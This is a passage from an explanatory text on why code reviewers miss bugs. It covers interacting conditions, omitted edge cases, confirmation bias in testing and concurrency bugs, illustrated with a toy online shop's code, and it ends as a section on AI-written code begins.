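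Another 18 participants saw orders that could mix parts of different files. The good order had the higher median, but the bad order had a slightly higher mean. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they had only 50 and split them among three comparisons. When asked which of the two large changes had been more complicated, 26 participants chose the one in the worse order, 13 chose the other and 11 saw no difference.

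Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most important or problematic files first. This could help if a tool can predict which files those are, but it may only shift the reviewer's attention away from the files that end up last. Grouping related files does not have this drawback, since its purpose is to bring the facts closer together. The two approaches can conflict when a risky file is related to an unimportant one.

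A third option is to divide a large change into several smaller ones. Programmers often put unrelated work into the same pull request, and separating it gives the reviewer less to search through each time. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) tested this with 28 professional developers and students. Participants first added three features to a small computer game to learn its code. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files, which gave one enemy a new behaviour and reorganised a function that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received both pieces of work in one pull request, and the other half received them separately.

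The changes contained three planted bugs, but the main benefit di Biase and colleagues report is fewer false positives, which are complaints about correct code. This saves time for the programmer who has to answer the complaints, but it does not mean that reviewers missed fewer bugs. Di Biase and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim (2015), in which students did better on review tasks with separated changes and took about as long.

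How well splitting works for delocalized defects probably depends on where the change is split. If a programmer separates two unrelated pieces of work, everything needed to find a bug in one of them can stay together. But suppose the online shop's programmer submits the line that empties the basket in one pull request and the function that prints the receipt in the next. The first reviewer sees a basket that nothing uses after payment, and the second sees a function that correctly prints whatever the basket contains. Both reviews are short and easy, but neither shows all four facts needed to find the bug.

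## Interacting state and missing edge cases

The shop's tax bug appears every time `check_out` runs, charging 48 cents too little for a mug. Other bugs appear only after a particular sequence of events. A line that uses stored information can work for thousands of customers and fail for the next, even though nobody has changed the code. To check such a line, a reviewer has to consider both where its values come from and the different states the program could be in when it reaches that line.

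### Eight combinations and one crash

Suppose the shop gets its exchange rates from a bank and keeps each one in a cache called `saved`, so that it need not ask again for an hour:

```
def get_rate(currency, retrying):
    cached = currency in saved
    expired = older_than_an_hour(currency)
    if cached and not expired:
        return saved[currency]
    if expired and retrying:
        return saved[currency]
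    return ask_bank(currency)
```

The function `ask_bank` fetches the current rate and saves it. If the bank doesn't answer, the program calls `get_rate` once more with `retrying` set to true. On that call, `get_rate` returns the saved rate even if it has expired, because an old rate is better than none. A currency that the shop has never looked up counts as expired. When memory runs short, the program deletes some saved rates but keeps the times when it saved them, so a rate can also be missing without having expired.

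The three yes/no conditions make eight combinations:

| Cached | Expired | Retrying | What the function does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Returns the saved rate | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Returns the saved rate | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks the bank | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Returns the old rate | Yes |
| No | No | No | Asks the bank | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Asks the bank again | Yes |
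| No | Yes | No | Asks the bank | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Looks for a saved rate that does not exist, and crashes | No |

The crash happens, for example, when a customer is the first to pay in Icelandic krónur and the bank fails to answer the first request. If someone else had paid in krónur that morning, the same call would have worked. The faulty condition, `expired and retrying`, looks reasonable because the word "expired" suggests there is an old rate to fall back on. Changing it to `cached and retrying` fixes the bug.

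Each added yes/no condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of pairs grows more slowly. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with four possible settings each, or 180 settings in total. At a minute each, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to check all the combinations but three hours to check all the pair settings. It therefore matters how many conditions a typical bug depends on and how many a person can think about together.

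### How many interacting variables people can interpret

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with the kind of data used. Each problem paired a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic with an incomplete description, and participants chose the wording that matched the graph.

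One topic was people's preferences for different cakes. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4 (invented figures). Their preference for fresh cake is 1 point for chocolate and 4 points for carrot, so the flavour changes the preference by 3 points. This is an interaction between two variables. With a third variable, such as icing, the reader has to work out that change for both iced and plain cakes, then compare the two results. A fourth variable adds another level of comparison.

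The researchers chose this task because a person has to consider all the variables together and can't easily split the problem into smaller ones. They also tried to keep the amount of reading constant, for example by comparing one four-variable problem with two three-variable problems that together had the same number of bars.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five variables, participants did no better than chance. They became less confident as the problems got harder. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article on the study, quotes comments such as "I kept losing information". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most that people can process at once.

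This number matches Cowan's four chunks, perhaps not by coincidence. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that working memory and reasoning have related limits, one on the number of items a person can keep active and the other on the number of relationships between them. In a 1998 University of Queensland news release, Halford had already described something close to a depth failure, in which people have "all the requisite knowledge and skills" but have to integrate too much information in a single decision.

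Part of this result probably applies to code. The participants could refer to the graph, so remembering numbers was not their only difficulty, and familiarity with this type of graph did not remove the limit. A reviewer who can look back at the code may similarly struggle to relate several conditions. Making notes might help, but the evidence from reasoning puzzles is unclear. *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* describes a pilot study in which some people could note partial solutions on a sketchpad. The researchers expected memory capacity to matter less for these people, but the results went against this.

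The main difference is that a reader can usually split code into cases. Someone checking `get_rate` can suppose the program is retrying and has no saved rate, then ask what happens if `expired` is true. They never have to relate all three conditions at once, and could check a function with eight conditions the same way if they had time to go through 256 cases. They can also group `cached and not expired` into one chunk, "a fresh rate". So a reviewer may still be able to find a bug that depends on five conditions, but the experiment suggests they are unlikely to do so without working through the cases.

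Unlike a reviewer, participants also knew how many variables mattered, because the description mentioned them all. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision. A reviewer who takes `expired` to mean that an old rate exists has simplified the task in this way, perhaps without feeling overloaded.

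### How many conditions trigger real failures

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions have to coincide before real software fails. They analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. A single condition was enough to trigger 67 per cent of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93 per cent, and three or fewer triggered 98 per cent.

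Wallace and Kuhn reviewed recalls of medical devices. In 106 of the 109 cases with enough information, the failure needed no more than two conditions, and the most complex failure needed four. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed only when both its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

Failures in the Apache web server were more complicated. According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), about 40 per cent needed one condition, another 30 per cent needed two, and almost 90 per cent needed three or fewer. The most conditions any failure needed in these studies was six. The US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the "interaction rule", and its *Our Research Program* states that the rule has held in thousands of failure reports.

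Some notorious failures needed only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which made a number conversion fail. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in a database field made a program divide by zero, and the ship's network crashed.

If most failures depend on one to three conditions, they are within the limit that Halford and colleagues found. When a failure depends on two out of ten binary conditions, the reviewer has to relate only two settings, but there are 180 possible pairs of settings to consider. With three conditions, there are 960 possible combinations. For bugs of this kind, the number of possible combinations is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of conditions in each one.

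However, a reader may need more facts to foresee a failure than there are conditions that trigger it. The shop's empty receipt bug appears with every order, but a reviewer has to combine four facts to find it in the code. For the Yorktown, a reviewer would have had to know that the field could contain zero, that the program divided by it, that nothing handled the resulting error, and that the error could spread. Kuhn and colleagues' finding that testers can often trigger a failure with few settings therefore doesn't show that reviewers can find its cause with few facts.

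The data may also leave out the most complicated failures. More than two-thirds of the 342 medical recalls lacked enough information to count the conditions, and a failure that needs a rare combination may be hard to reproduce and describe. For the web browser and server, the counts may instead be too high, because Kuhn and Reilly counted a condition whenever they could not tell whether it mattered.

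Kuhn and colleagues found that failures during development took more conditions to trigger than failures in finished products. They had expected the opposite, because simple bugs should already be gone from a finished product. They call for more studies and warn that counting combinations of settings may work less well for software that depends on complex sequences of events, such as the order in which threads run. Earlier events also affect the cache, but only by determining whether a rate exists and how old it is, so a table of conditions can still cover it.

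### Bugs with no wrong line

To find the bug in `get_rate`, a reviewer has to notice a missing check. Many edge-case bugs are similar errors of omission, where each line is sensible but the code doesn't handle an unusual situation. For example, the function `highest`, which finds the highest price in a list, starts with `largest = prices[0]`, so it crashes if the list is empty. A reader who recognises "find the maximum" and moves on may miss this because no line looks wrong.

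*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports that 30 per cent of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java programs, involved omitted code. The paper surveys tools that compare the lines a program runs in passing and failing tests, then rank those lines by how likely they are to be at fault. These tools, like slicers, have trouble with omissions, because they cannot rank a line that is missing.

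People seem to have similar trouble. According to human-error research cited in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), people rarely detect omissions, especially when they have misinterpreted the situation. In an experiment by Brown and Gould (1987), 44 per cent of the spreadsheets that participants built contained errors other than omissions, and 63 per cent contained errors when omissions were counted. So in about a fifth of the spreadsheets, the only errors were omissions.

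It is much less clear how many more missing lines than wrong lines reviewers overlook in code. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found almost no studies that directly measured how difficult different defects are to detect. In the experiments it covers, functional testing (based on what the program should do) found an average of 53 per cent of defects, and structural testing (based on the code) found 55 per cent. These averages include all kinds of defect, so they may hide a difference for omissions, which structural testing might find less often because a missing line gives the tester nothing to cover.

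*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which AI models had to criticise an answer key with planted defects. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can question only items it can name, so it must list everything that should be there before it can certify that nothing is missing. People may do better or worse than these models, but the argument applies to them too. A reviewer can check the lines of `highest` by reading them, but has to think of an empty list to find the missing case.

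### Tests that confirm expectations

People testing software tend to choose inputs they expect to work. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), participants with varying expertise mostly tested only what the specification explicitly said the software should do. More expertise and fuller specifications reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

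An earlier review of the group's work, *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993), reports that testers ran about four tests meant to show that a program worked for every one that challenged it. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, also had people think aloud while testing, and concluded that the specification determines which ideas testers consider. If a specification says that `highest` returns the highest price in a list, a tester will probably try 3, 8 and 5, and perhaps a list with two equal prices, but nothing in the specification suggests trying an empty list.

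Salman, Turhan and colleagues studied the same tendency in an experiment and three replications (*Confirmation bias and time pressure*, 2023). In the original experiment in Oulu, 43 master's students designed tests for a music app from its written requirements. The researchers counted a test as consistent if it checked something the requirements stated, and as inconsistent if it went beyond them. For example, if the requirements specify only that a phone number field accepts digits, entering a plus sign is an inconsistent test.

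The researchers identified 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones. They measured bias as the share of the consistent tests a student wrote minus the share of the inconsistent ones. A student who wrote nine consistent and five inconsistent tests would score 9/18 − 5/50 = 0.4, and a score of zero means no bias. The students wrote considerably more consistent tests, although their teachers had encouraged them to think of inconsistent ones. Half the students had 30 minutes instead of 60, which made no clear difference in Oulu, but time pressure did increase the bias in the combined results of all four experiments.

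This score doesn't measure how many bugs the students would have missed, since they never ran their tests. Testing the stated requirements first is also sensible, because a program that doesn't meet them is useless. But *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey, cites studies that link the bias to more defects in released software. Code reviewers may have the same bias when they choose an input to trace in their heads. A reviewer who traces `get_rate` for dollars, with a fresh rate in the cache, learns only that the ordinary case works.

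### Not knowing a case and not thinking of it

A reviewer can miss an edge case despite knowing everything needed to spot it. Every programmer knows that a list can be empty and that an empty list has no first item. If someone asks "what if there are no prices?", the reviewer will see the bug in `highest` at once, without learning any new fact. This is therefore a depth failure, in which the reviewer did not enumerate the possibilities.

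Other edge cases require knowledge of the subject. Suppose the shop stores every price in the smallest unit of its currency and divides by 100 to display it. This works for dollars and euros, but the yen has no smaller unit in use, so a price of 1,240 yen appears as 12.40. If a reviewer misses the bug because they don't know this, the miss is a knowledge failure.

To tell the two apart, a researcher could first ask the reviewer what the code does in the case they missed, and reveal the relevant fact only if that question isn't enough. Some bugs involve both difficulties. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI coding agents, used a program that merges overlapping class times. The faulty version compared times with `<=` where it needed `<`, so it merged a class that ended at 10:00 with one that began at 10:00. To catch this bug, a reviewer has to think of back-to-back classes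 and know that the timetable should keep them separate.

### Making a computer list the cases

A combination table makes listing the cases mechanical. The reviewer writes down the conditions, a computer or a careful person lists their combinations, and the reviewer considers each row separately. In the table for `get_rate`, the crash has its own row, so it is hard to overlook, and the reviewer can find it without relating all three conditions in their head.

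With ten conditions, the table has 1,024 rows, and testers use pairwise testing to avoid running them all. Every pair of settings has to occur in at least one test, but one test can cover many pairs. These four tests cover all 12 pairs of settings for `get_rate`:

| Test | Cached | Expired | Retrying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Returns the saved rate |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Asks the bank |
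| 3 | No | No | Yes | Asks the bank again |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Returns the old rate |

All four tests pass despite the bug. The crash occurs only when three particular settings are combined, and pairwise tests include a given combination of three only by chance. The other four rows of the full table also cover all 12 pairs, and one of them contains the combination that causes the crash.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six settings where possible. This takes fewer tests than there are combinations, because each test covers many of them. For example, ten on/off conditions form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test sets all ten conditions and so covers 120 of these combinations. *LogiGear Magazine's Combinatorial Software Testing*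 shows a set of 13 tests that covers all 960.

The savings are greater when conditions have more than two values. Kuhn and colleagues describe a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible combinations. It has 48,450,000 four-way combinations, but each test covers 4,845 of them, so 10,000 tests could be enough in theory. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be needed in practice, which a computer would have to generate because nobody could write that many by hand.

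An input such as a price has far more than ten possible values, so the tester has to divide them into groups that the program should treat alike and try one or two values from each. This works only if someone thinks of the right groups. If a tester lists only "short" and "long" for a list of prices, no combination of inputs will include an empty list. Similarly, testing the shop's refunds from a table of conditions won't reveal that a changed exchange rate causes a wrong refund unless someone includes that change as a condition.

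Property-based testing generates inputs automatically. The tester describes what kind of input the function takes and states a property that should hold for every result, and a tool tries hundreds of random inputs. Here is a property for `highest`:

```
def check(prices):
    result = highest(prices)
    assert result in prices
    for p in prices:
        assert p <= result
```

Each `assert` line stops the test if the condition after it is false. The result must be one of the prices, and no price may be higher. If the tool generates lists of any length, it will soon try an empty one and `highest` will crash, even if the tester didn't think of that case beforehand.

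Random inputs work well when a bug depends on a few common settings. If each condition in `get_rate` is true in half the tests, each test has a one in eight chance of causing the crash, and the chance that 20 tests all miss it is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7 per cent. Random inputs rarely find a bug that needs one exact value out of a million, so random testing tools usually also deliberately try zero, empty lists and other typical edge cases.

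### Stating the correct result

All these methods produce cases, but someone still has to say what the program should do in each. Testers call a source of correct results an oracle. A crash is easy to recognise without one. But if `get_rate` returned yesterday's rate when it should have requested a new one from the bank, a test would catch the error only if it compared the result with the correct rate.

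*Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) measures how many faults tests can detect without assertions. The researchers planted small faults in several programs and switched off every assertion in the test suites. The tests still ran the same code but caught only 10.0 to 59.6 per cent of the faults, depending on the program, mainly through crashes.

An oracle can be hard to write. The tester could calculate a few expected rates by hand, but not 20,000. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) discuss using a formal model, which describes precisely what the software should do, so that a computer can work out the expected results. Someone has to write that model, and it can contain the same mistake as the program. A property is easier to write but may be too weak. If the check for `highest` had only its first `assert`, a function that always returned the first price would pass for every non-empty list.

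The empty list also shows that someone sometimes has to decide what the correct result is. No number can satisfy `result in prices` when there are no prices, so the tester has to choose whether `highest` should report an error or return something like 0, and then change the property to match. Similarly, the table for `get_rate` lists an old exchange rate as correct when the bank doesn't answer. If the shop's contract with the bank forbids using rates more than an hour old, the fourth row is wrong too. A tester who has never read the contract wouldn't discover this by listing every combination or by running a test for each.

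## Concurrent code and the number of possible orderings

A table of conditions can list every state a program might be in when it reaches a line, but not the order in which two parts of the program run. That order matters in concurrent code, which runs several sequences of steps, called threads, at once. An online shop might handle each customer's request in a separate thread so that one slow payment doesn't hold up everyone else. Threads can read and change the same data, and some bugs appear only when steps from different threads run in a particular order.

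### Two threads and one balance

Suppose the shop keeps a credit balance for each customer and adds to it with this function:

```
def add_credit(customer, amount):
    old = balance[customer]
    new = old + amount
    balance[customer] = new
```

A customer has $50 of credit. A $30 refund and a $20 gift card arrive at the same moment, and a separate thread handles each. The balance should end at $100. An interleaving is one possible order in which the steps of concurrent threads can run, and this one gives a different result:

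| Step | Refund thread | Gift card thread | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 50 | | 50 |
| 2 | | Reads 50 | 50 |
| 3 | Calculates 80 | | 50 |
| 4 | Writes 80 | | 80 |
| 5 | | Calculates 70 | 80 |
| 6 | | Writes 70 | 70 |

The gift card thread read the balance before the refund thread changed it, so it added $20 to the old amount and overwrote the refund. Programmers call this a lost update. Each thread has its own `old` and `new`, and each calculates correctly from the balance it read.

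Two threads of *m* and *n* steps have (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!) interleavings, because choosing which of the *m* + *n* positions belong to one thread fixes the whole order. With three steps each, there are 20 interleavings. Only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the correct result here. Of the other 18, nine end at $70 and nine at $80. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings.

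A reviewer can simplify the problem by ignoring the addition, which uses only the thread's own variables. Each thread then has one read and one write, and these four operations can run in six orders. The update is lost in the four orders in which both threads read before either writes. Someone who has seen this bug can remember it as a single chunk and look for it wherever code reads a shared value, changes it and writes it back. The line in `catalogue.py` that counts customers' views of each item, `views[item] = views[item] + 1`, has the same bug.

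### Why tests miss these bugs

The 20 interleavings are not equally likely at run time. Although 18 of them are wrong, the two correct ones are by far the most common. Suppose `add_credit` takes a microsecond (an invented figure). If two threads each call it at a random moment within the same second, the calls have about a two-in-a-million chance of overlapping. A test that repeats this 1,000 times has about a 0.2 per cent chance of losing an update, but a shop with a million such pairs of calls a day would lose about two updates a day.

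A failure this rare is also hard to investigate. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) quotes a programmer who worked on the Mozilla browser all day and saw one bug "only once a day". In another case, Mozilla's programmers could not reproduce a failure, guessed at the cause and submitted an incorrect fix.

### Types of concurrency bug

The names for these bugs describe what goes wrong between the threads:

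| Type | Definition | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data race | Two threads access the same variable with nothing to coordinate them, and at least one of them writes to it | Two threads update a balance at once |
| Atomicity violation | Another thread interferes with steps that the programmer meant to run as a unit | A thread checks that one mug is left, and another sells it before the first can |
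| Order violation | A step runs before another that the programmer expected to come first | A thread prints an order number that another has not yet set |
| Deadlock | Threads wait for each other in a circle, or a thread waits for itself, so they never continue | One thread holds the basket and waits for the stock list, while another holds the stock list and waits for the basket |

Programmers often coordinate threads with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If `add_credit` held a lock during all three steps, no other call could come between them. A programmer might instead lock each access separately:

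```
def add_credit(customer, amount):
    with lock:
        old = balance[customer]
    new = old + amount
    with lock:
        balance[customer] = new
```

This version has no data race, because the threads can never access the balance at the same time. But both can still read $50 before either writes, so the atomicity violation remains. A reviewer who only checks that every access has a lock would approve it.

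### How much a reviewer has to combine

Lu and colleagues examined 105 real concurrency bugs from Mozilla, the MySQL database, the Apache web server and the OpenOffice suite. Thirty-one were deadlocks, and 72 of the other 74 were atomicity or order violations.

For each bug, they looked for the smallest set of memory accesses (reads and writes of shared variables) that guarantees a failure when executed in a certain order. For deadlocks, they counted acquisitions and releases of resources such as locks instead of memory accesses.

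| What the bug involves | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| No more than two threads | 101 of 105 (96%) |
| Only one variable | 49 of the 74 that were not deadlocks (66%) |
| No more than four accesses or lock operations | 97 of 105 (92%) |

One MySQL bug involved three accesses to the same piece of text. One thread checked that the text existed and then read it again to print it. If another thread deleted the text between the check and the second read, the program crashed.

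Four accesses are close to the number of chunks that working memory can hold, so once someone points them out, most reviewers should be able to follow how the failure happens. Finding them is harder. Two threads that each access shared data 50 times have about 10²⁹ interleavings. Their 100 accesses form 3,921,225 groups of four, which is still far more than a person could check, so a reviewer has to guess which groups matter. Lu and colleagues recommend that testing tools try the possible orders within each small group.

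The number of accesses understates how many facts a reader has to combine, just as the number of triggering conditions does for other failures. To predict the MySQL crash, a reader must also know that another thread can delete the text at that moment. The sample may also leave out the most complicated bugs. Lu and colleagues searched more than half a million reports for words such as "race" and "deadlock" and chose only those that clearly explained the cause, which excluded any bug that nobody had managed to explain.

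Programmers sometimes reasoned wrongly about the order of execution even after they had found the bug. For 17 of the 57 Mozilla bugs, they released at least one faulty fix before the correct one. Of the 23 faulty fixes, six only made the original failure rarer, five introduced a new concurrency bug and 12 introduced a bug of another kind.

In one of these cases, a thread deleted stored items that another thread might still need. The programmers added a flag that the deleting thread set before deleting and the other thread checked before using the items. But the deleting thread could still set the flag and delete everything just after the other thread had checked. The final fix added a second flag to make the deleting thread wait. The programmers already knew which two operations conflicted, so their mistake looks like a depth failure. Fixes for ordinary bugs can be faulty too, and the study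 doesn't compare the two, so it does not show how much concurrency added to the difficulty.

### Bugs in Go and the Linux kernel

A later study, *Understanding Real-World Concurrency Bugs in Go* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), analysed 171 concurrency bugs in six programs written in the language Go, including Docker and Kubernetes, which companies use to run software on servers. Go encourages programmers to have threads communicate by sending messages. More than half of the bugs came from problems specific to Go.

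Programmers still need to think about the order of events when threads communicate by passing messages. A thread that is waiting for a message will wait forever if the thread that should have sent it has already stopped. A reviewer who has learned to look for missing locks may not think of this case.

*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 bugs fixed in the kernel between 2019 and 2023. Atomicity and order violations made up 137 of the 151 bugs that were not deadlocks, and all but three of the 200 needed no more than two threads to occur. This is close to the result from 2008, although the programs were very different.

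In the kernel, however, a reviewer has to consider more than the number of threads suggests. Over a quarter of the bugs (55) appeared only when an interrupt occurred. An interrupt is a signal, often from a device such as a network card, that makes the processor pause a thread at almost any point and run other code. Gong and colleagues did not count that code as a separate thread.

In one deadlock, a thread held a lock that a second thread needed. An interrupt paused the first thread to run code that needed another lock, which the second thread held. Neither thread could continue, and neither could the interrupt code, but the study counts this as a bug with two threads.

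Of the 49 deadlocks, 16 involved only one thread, and even these can be hard to see. In one of them, a function for USB devices took a lock and called another function. Four calls later, the same thread tried to take the lock again and waited for itself to release it. One of these calls went through a variable that could refer to many functions, only one of which led to the bug. A reviewer has to connect only two attempts to take the lock, but must follow the right chain of calls to find them.

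Concurrency bugs stayed in the kernel for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs in general. Only 7.5 per cent came with instructions or a program for reproducing the failure. A bug that rarely causes a failure can survive for years because nobody has a reason to look for it, so the difference in age does not necessarily mean that reviewers find concurrency bugs harder to see.

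### How students debug threads

Studies of people reasoning about threads are much rarer than studies of the bugs. In the most detailed work, Fleming (2009), in *Successful Strategies for Debugging Concurrent Software*, filmed 15 computer science students who thought aloud while trying to repair a small server program. It used code like this to hand requests to its threads:

```
def take_request():
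    with lock:
        if len(requests) == 0:
            wait_for_request()
        return requests.pop()
```

A thread releases the lock while it waits and takes it back after another thread signals that there is work. Suppose two threads are waiting and both receive a signal. The first to run can empty the list, and the other then tries to take a request that no longer exists. Changing `if` to `while` fixes the bug because each thread then checks the list again after waking.

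Twelve of the 15 students traced the failure to the right part of the code, but only eight could explain and fix it, and two of these eight introduced a new bug. All eight worked out how several threads could interact to produce the error, a strategy that Fleming calls failure-trace modelling. Three of the seven who failed also did this. Only four students worked out the complete sequence that led to the failure.

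Recognising a familiar pattern also helped. Six students knew that code of this kind normally uses `while`, and all six fixed the bug. The other nine did not notice that the program broke the pattern, although a recent lecture had covered it. *A study of student strategies for the corrective maintenance of concurrent software* (Fleming, Kraemer and colleagues, 2008) recommends that universities train students to apply these strategies.

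The students understood the separate parts of the program better than the ways the parts could interact. In a questionnaire afterwards, they scored 84 per cent on questions about topics such as which data the threads shared, but 55 per cent on questions about how one event could lead to another. Fleming also mapped the possible causes of the failure and recorded which ones each student considered. Students usually checked causes that involved a single thread, but few students checked most of the causes that involved several threads. This might mean people have trouble thinking of such causes, but some students may instead have stopped looking once they found the bug, or been tired after two hours of work.

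In Fleming's study, seven of the ten people who read the whole program systematically fixed the bug, compared with one of the five others. Fleming concludes that systematic reading did not lead to success, unlike in the earlier study of programmers who modified a personnel database. With so few people, a difference this large can occur by chance, but the study cannot rule out that systematic reading helps.

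Students tended to fail when they changed the code and reran it instead of understanding it. All seven students who failed had tried changes with no clear reason to expect them to work, compared with three of the eight who succeeded. A run without a failure might only mean that the threads happened to run in a harmless order.

### Thinking with and without diagrams

The students in that study had done most of their reasoning in their heads. To test whether drawing would help, Fleming taught threads to undergraduates in two lectures and then gave 44 of them four questions about another small server. Each question described a sequence of events in three threads, and the students had to decide whether the code allowed it and, if so, whether it led to an error. One group drew a sequence diagram for each question, with a column for each thread and time running down the page, much like the table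 for the shop's balance. The other group was not allowed to draw or write notes.

The students who drew diagrams answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 31 per cent for the others (*p* = 0.005), although the two groups had scored equally well on an earlier test. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33 per cent, and the students without diagrams did no better than that.

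The benefit was greatest on the two questions in which execution switched between threads most often. On one of these, 64 per cent of the diagram group answered correctly, compared with 14 per cent of the other group. A score so far below chance suggests that many students followed the same mistaken sequence rather than guessing. The difference on the two simpler questions was small enough to be due to chance.

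Drawing may have helped by storing the state of each thread, or by making students work through every step. Fleming, Kraemer and colleagues (2010) report in *Debugging concurrent software* that students whose diagrams had more detail and fewer errors tended to do better. As with traces on scratch paper, the students who drew the best diagrams may have been the ones who understood the code best. The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence because the students did not choose whether to draw. However, code reviewers can usually take notes, so the experiment probably overstates how much a diagram would help them.

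In *Design and evaluation of extensions to UML sequence diagrams*, Xie, Kraemer and colleagues (2009) also found that diagrams showing how threads coordinate helped novices understand concurrent programs. Several of the same researchers worked on these studies, so independent replications would be useful.

All these studies tested students or novices, and there is little evidence on professionals. Fleming warns that students may not behave like programmers in general and calls for studies of practitioners. The faulty fixes in Mozilla show that experienced programmers also make mistakes about the order of events, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a diagram would have prevented the mistakes. Someone who works with threads every day may have learned patterns that the students didn't know.

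### What a race detector finds

A race detector does part of the reviewer's search. One common kind runs the program and records which locks each thread holds when it accesses a variable. If two threads access the same variable without a lock in common, and at least one of them writes to it, the tool reports both lines, so the reviewer can think about those two lines instead of the whole program. It could report the lines in the original `add_credit` even in a run where the balance ended correctly at $100.

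Some reports are false alarms, because a data race can be harmless. For example, a thread may repeatedly read a variable without a lock until another thread changes it to signal that work is finished. To decide whether a reported race matters, the reviewer has to know what the programmer intended. If most reported races are harmless, reviewers may start to ignore the reports.

The tool also misses bugs that are not data races. It would report nothing for the version of `add_credit` that locks the read and the write separately. Gong and colleagues describe a similar bug in Linux, where each access to a shared counter was safe but another thread could act after the counter was read and before the result was used. Order violations can remain even when every access has a lock, because locks do not determine which thread goes first.

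About a third of the non-deadlock bugs in the 2008 study involved more than one variable. In one Mozilla bug, three variables held a text, the position where its useful part began, and the length of that part. One thread could draw the text on the screen when another had updated only some of the variables, and the program could crash. A detector that examines each variable separately does not account for the relationship among the three.

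A tool that monitors a running program cannot report on code that never runs. Gong and colleagues found that 90 of the 200 Linux bugs depended on hardware missing from the simulated computers used by Syzbot, a service that continuously tests the kernel. Tools that analyse the code without running it avoid this limit, but they have difficulty identifying which functions a call can reach.

The records showed how 85 of the Linux bugs were found. Developers found 56 through code review, their own tests or debugging, and automated testing found the other 29. Tools that analyse code without running it found none. The study grouped review with testing and debugging, so these figures do not show how many bugs reviewers find by reading.

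### What a model checker explores

A model checker controls the order in which threads run and tests one interleaving after another for errors. For the shop's balance, it could try all 20 interleavings and report an exact sequence that ends at $70. A reviewer given that sequence no longer has to find the bug or imagine how it happens.

Larger programs have too many interleavings to try them all, so some model checkers start with those in which the computer switches between threads only a few times. Of the 184,756 interleavings for two threads of ten steps, just 182 have three switches or fewer:

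| Switches between threads | Interleavings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 162 |

A lost update needs only two switches, because one thread can read the balance before the other runs and write after it finishes. Lu and colleagues think their findings support limiting the number of switches a checker tries, since most of the bugs they studied depended on the order of a few accesses. But a checker that stops after three switches doesn't test the remaining 184,574 interleavings, which may include a rarer bug.

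A model checker can detect a crash or a deadlock by itself, but it can detect a wrong result only if someone specifies the correct one, such as a final balance of $100. It may also miss a bug if it uses the wrong inputs or leaves out interrupts.

A reviewer can check every interleaving of the written steps and still miss a bug, because some processors let a step take effect later than its place in the code suggests. Gong and colleagues describe a Linux bug of this kind on PowerPC processors. Two threads each marked themselves as finished, then checked whether both had finished and, if so, reset a timer. If the steps took effect in the written order, whichever thread marked itself last would always see both marks. On PowerPC, each thread could make its check before its own mark took effect, so neither reset the timer.

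## Errors in AI-written code, sorted by what a reader must combine

People wrote most of the faulty code described so far, but AI language models now also write a good deal of software. They work as assistants that suggest code in an editor or as coding agents, which can search a project's files, change them, run the tests and submit the result for review. Reviewers can miss the same kinds of bug in this code. It is less clear how common each kind is, because researchers usually record what an error does, not what someone has to read to notice it.

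### What the counts include

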